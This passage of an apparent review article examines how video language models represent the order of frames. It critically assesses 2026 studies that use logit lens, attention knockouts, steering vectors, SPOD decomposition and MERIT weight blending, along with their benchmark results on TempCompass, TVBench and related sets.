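In a clip of someone standing up, the logit lens still found words related to sitting at a fixed token position after the person had started to rise, and words related to standing gradually replaced them. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the model recording successive states frame by frame without representing the transition. This interpretation fits the evidence on positions and motion in encoders, but the logit lens would miss a transition that the model represents in a form without a matching word.

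The study also changed the order of the frames, using only questions that each model had answered correctly with the frames in their original order. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell to 97 percent when nearby frames were swapped, 79 percent when the frames were shuffled, and 54 percent when they were reversed. Part of the drop from reversal may be correct behaviour, because a clip of someone taking a towel looks like someone putting one down when it is played backwards.

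On the role of cross-frame attention, *CircuitProbe* offers no direct test, since its knockouts only block links to the last token. Its further evidence comes from strengthening attention heads that spread their attention over many frames. If a head gives frame $t$ a share $p_t$ of its attention to the video, the effective number of frames is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_t p_t^2},$$

so a head that divides its attention equally between two frames scores 2. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the outputs of such heads in one group of layers at a time and measured accuracy on TempCompass. The best result was a gain for Qwen2.5-VL from 73.6 to 76.0 percent. It was the best of 36 combinations of model, frame count and layers, of which 16 lowered accuracy and 8 changed nothing. In the image-trained LLaVA-OneVision, strengthening the later layers always did harm.

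### Does the evidence fade?

Three further studies from 2026 start from the idea that video language models have more temporal information than their answers reveal. Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Before It Fades*, ran 50 clips forwards and backwards through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2.5-8B, with questions whose correct answer changes under reversal. For each layer $l$, they compared the last token's vectors in the two runs:

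$$\hat\tau_l=\frac{\lVert h_l^{\text{fwd}}-h_l^{\text{rev}}\rVert}{\lVert h_l^{\text{fwd}}\rVert}.$$

The difference was small in the early layers, peaked in the middle-to-late ones and shrank towards the output. The peak was much lower when the question was whether the clip was filmed indoors or outdoors, so the last token seems to collect information about order mainly when the question requires it. In one example, a middle layer favoured the correct answer for a reversed clip, but later layers switched to a wrong one. Shin and colleagues conclude that temporal information fades before it reaches the output.

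The ratio of the difference between the two vectors to their length can shrink without any loss of information. If the vectors have a length of 10 and differ by 3, the ratio is 0.30. If later layers add the same large component to both and the length grows to 30, the ratio drops to 0.10 while the difference stays at 3. A probe trained to read frame order from each layer would test directly whether information about that order fades.

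The proposed remedy takes the difference $\tau$ between the two runs at the peak layer and adds it to the last token in the later layers:

$$h'_l=h_l+\beta\,w_l\,\tau .$$

The number $\beta$ sets the overall strength, and the weights $w_l$ follow the measured decline. Accuracy rose on all three temporal benchmarks, the third of which, AoTBench, tests whether models notice the direction of time:

| Model | TempCompass | TVBench | AoTBench |
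|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.4 → 75.6 | 44.6 → 46.6 | 54.5 → 57.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1 → 78.0 | 49.9 → 52.6 | 56.6 → 59.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 70.9 → 73.6 | 57.2 → 58.3 | 54.6 → 56.6 |

Subtracting the vector $\tau$ instead of adding it lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 36 points on changing attributes and 27 on the order of events, but by less than a point on speed and on kinds of action. The vector therefore carries information about order.

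It is unclear whether the injection replaces something that faded. Qwen2.5-VL reached 75.6 percent on TempCompass with weights that follow the decline in the measured signal and 75.4 percent with equal weights. It still reached 75.1 percent with the weights in the opposite order, so that the injection grows where the signal declines.

The method could also work on a model in which nothing fades, because subtracting the backward score from the forward score cancels a constant bias. Suppose a positive score means "yes" and the model has a constant bias of +2. For a clip whose correct answer is "no", the order of the frames contributes −1 when the clip runs forwards and +1 when it runs backwards. The forward score is 1, so the model wrongly answers "yes", and the backward score is 3. Adding the difference, −2, to the forward score gives −1, which corresponds to the correct answer.

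Kim and colleagues trace wrong answers to an earlier stage. When their 7B model answered incorrectly, information moved from the video to the answer in the same way as when it answered correctly. Blocking attention between frames made some wrong answers less likely and others more likely. They attribute the first kind of error to misleading comparisons between frames and the second to reliance on static appearance. One could decide between the two accounts by counting how often the middle layers favour the right answer before a wrong output, and the wrong answer before a right one.

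### Amplifying what changes between frames

Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SPOD*, argue that static and linguistic expectations suppress temporal evidence. Their method averages the tokens of each frame in a late layer, subtracts each frame's vector from the next, and finds the four main directions of these differences. It finds four more directions in the text tokens, after removing whatever overlaps with the first four, and calls these the prior. The model's final vector then splits into a temporal part, a prior part and a remainder, which the method rescales:

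$$\hat h=1.2\,h_{\text{temporal}}+0.5\,h_{\text{prior}}+h_{\text{rest}} .$$

On VidHalluc, a benchmark of false statements about videos, three 7B models gained an average of 10.07 points. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rose from 64.2 to 73.5. The 72B version's gains were mostly smaller, between 1.0 and 7.2 points on the four tasks.

If suppressed temporal evidence were the main problem, amplifying it should bring much of the benefit. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the scores on two tasks about scene changes and their order were:

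| Change to the final vector | Scene changes | Order of scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 59.2 |
| Temporal part × 1.2 | 63.3 | 61.7 |
| Prior part × 0.5 | 61.5 | 59.8 |
| Both | 67.4 | 68.2 |

Together, the two changes produce two to three times the sum of their separate gains, which amplification alone doesn't explain. Halving four random directions instead, while keeping the temporal boost, would show whether it matters that the second set comes from the text.

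"Temporal" is also a loose name for the first set. If a clip cuts from a kitchen to a street, the difference between the frames is "street minus kitchen". Playing the clip backwards gives "kitchen minus street", which points the opposite way along the same line. The method therefore amplifies whatever distinguishes the frames, and information about their order must come from the vector it rescales.

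### Restoring the original language model

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Adaptation*, locate the loss in training. Teaching a language model to process images and video changes its weights, and in the three model families they tested, the adapted version did worse than the original on temporal questions in plain text. Their method, MERIT, blends the two sets of attention weights. With $\theta^M_l$ as the adapted weights of layer $l$ and $\theta^N_l$ as the original ones, a layer chosen for restoration gets

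$$\theta_l=(1-\alpha)\,\theta^M_l+\alpha\,\theta^N_l ,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1. The other layers get the reverse mixture. An evolutionary search tries up to 8,001 combinations and keeps the one that most improves temporal reasoning without harming temporal perception.

On the 177 reasoning questions used in the search, LongVA-7B's accuracy rose from 40.1 to 49.7 percent, InternVL3-8B's from 52.0 to 57.6, and Qwen3-VL-4B's from 45.2 to 46.9, a gain of three questions. A search over thousands of candidates will find some improvement on 177 questions by luck, so results on other benchmarks are better evidence. On the reasoning questions of LVBench, a set of very long videos, the same three models gained 1.5, 2.0 and 7.0 points. For Qwen3-VL-4B, blending all attention layers in the same way brought 4.0 of the 7.0 points, so much of that gain doesn't depend on the choice of layers.

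The text-only comparison is the best evidence for this explanation because it shows a loss without relying on a repair. It is consistent with the finding that video training teaches a model to relate frames, since the same training could improve the comparison of frames and weaken the reasoning that follows.

The repairs can't establish which explanation is right. On TempCompass with 16 frames, Qwen2.5-VL gained 2.4 points from strengthening attention heads and 2.2 from reinjecting the difference, although the first method is meant to correct underused heads and the second a fading signal. A gain shows that a change helps the model, but to support the explanation behind the change, the gain would also have to disappear in a control that leaves the supposed defect in place. Reversing the weights in *Before It Fades* removed less than a quarter of the gain.

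### What a knockout can establish

Knockout, like removing frames from a clip, puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. If a token in frame 8 normally gives 70 percent of its attention to earlier frames, blocking those links makes its own frame count more than three times as much. The answer could change because of this imbalance rather than the missing information. The small losses from blocking the second half of the layers don't rule this out, because by then the question tokens contain most of the information they need from the video, and damage to the video tokens no longer matters. A gentler test would keep the attention weights unchanged and replace the information from other frames with the corresponding information from the same clip played backwards.

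Information can also get around a block. The residual stream carries forward what earlier layers have added, so a token may already contain information from the other frames when the blocked window begins. Kim and colleagues saw only marginal effects when they blocked a single layer, but clear effects with windows of 5, 9 or 13 layers. They also gradually extended the block from the first layer to the last, and in the opposite direction, and found that accuracy fell substantially only when the block covered the early and middle layers. But even when every layer is blocked, the question's tokens can still attend to each frame and combine information across frames, so a small loss in accuracy doesn't show that the model doesn't use temporal information.

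Using only correctly answered questions creates another problem because it keeps lucky guesses, which Kim and colleagues meant to exclude. Their 7B model scores 51.5 percent on TVBench, where random guessing yields 33.3. If the model answers each question either reliably or at random, it answers 27 percent reliably and gets another 24 percent right by chance, so almost half of its correct answers are luck. Any disturbance can change those answers. Keeping only questions that the model still answers correctly when the options are reordered would remove many of the lucky guesses.

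### Larger models and longer answers

Most of the models in these experiments have 4 to 14 billion parameters and receive 8 to 32 frames. On TVBench, the four models Kim and colleagues studied score at least 31 points below Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader in November 2026. Knockout requires access to a model's internal computation, so outside researchers can't repeat these tests on the leading commercial systems.

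Step-by-step reasoning may also change the route that information takes, because the model can attend to the words it has already written. Kim and colleagues tested this on a small scale by letting their 7B model describe videos freely. The more verbs the model had already written, such as "swings" or "runs", the more the next verb depended on the written text and the less it depended on direct links to the video and the question. A model that writes hundreds of words before answering may therefore compare many of the frames in its text. Blocking the links from that text to the video at successive points in the answer would show when the model stops using the frames.
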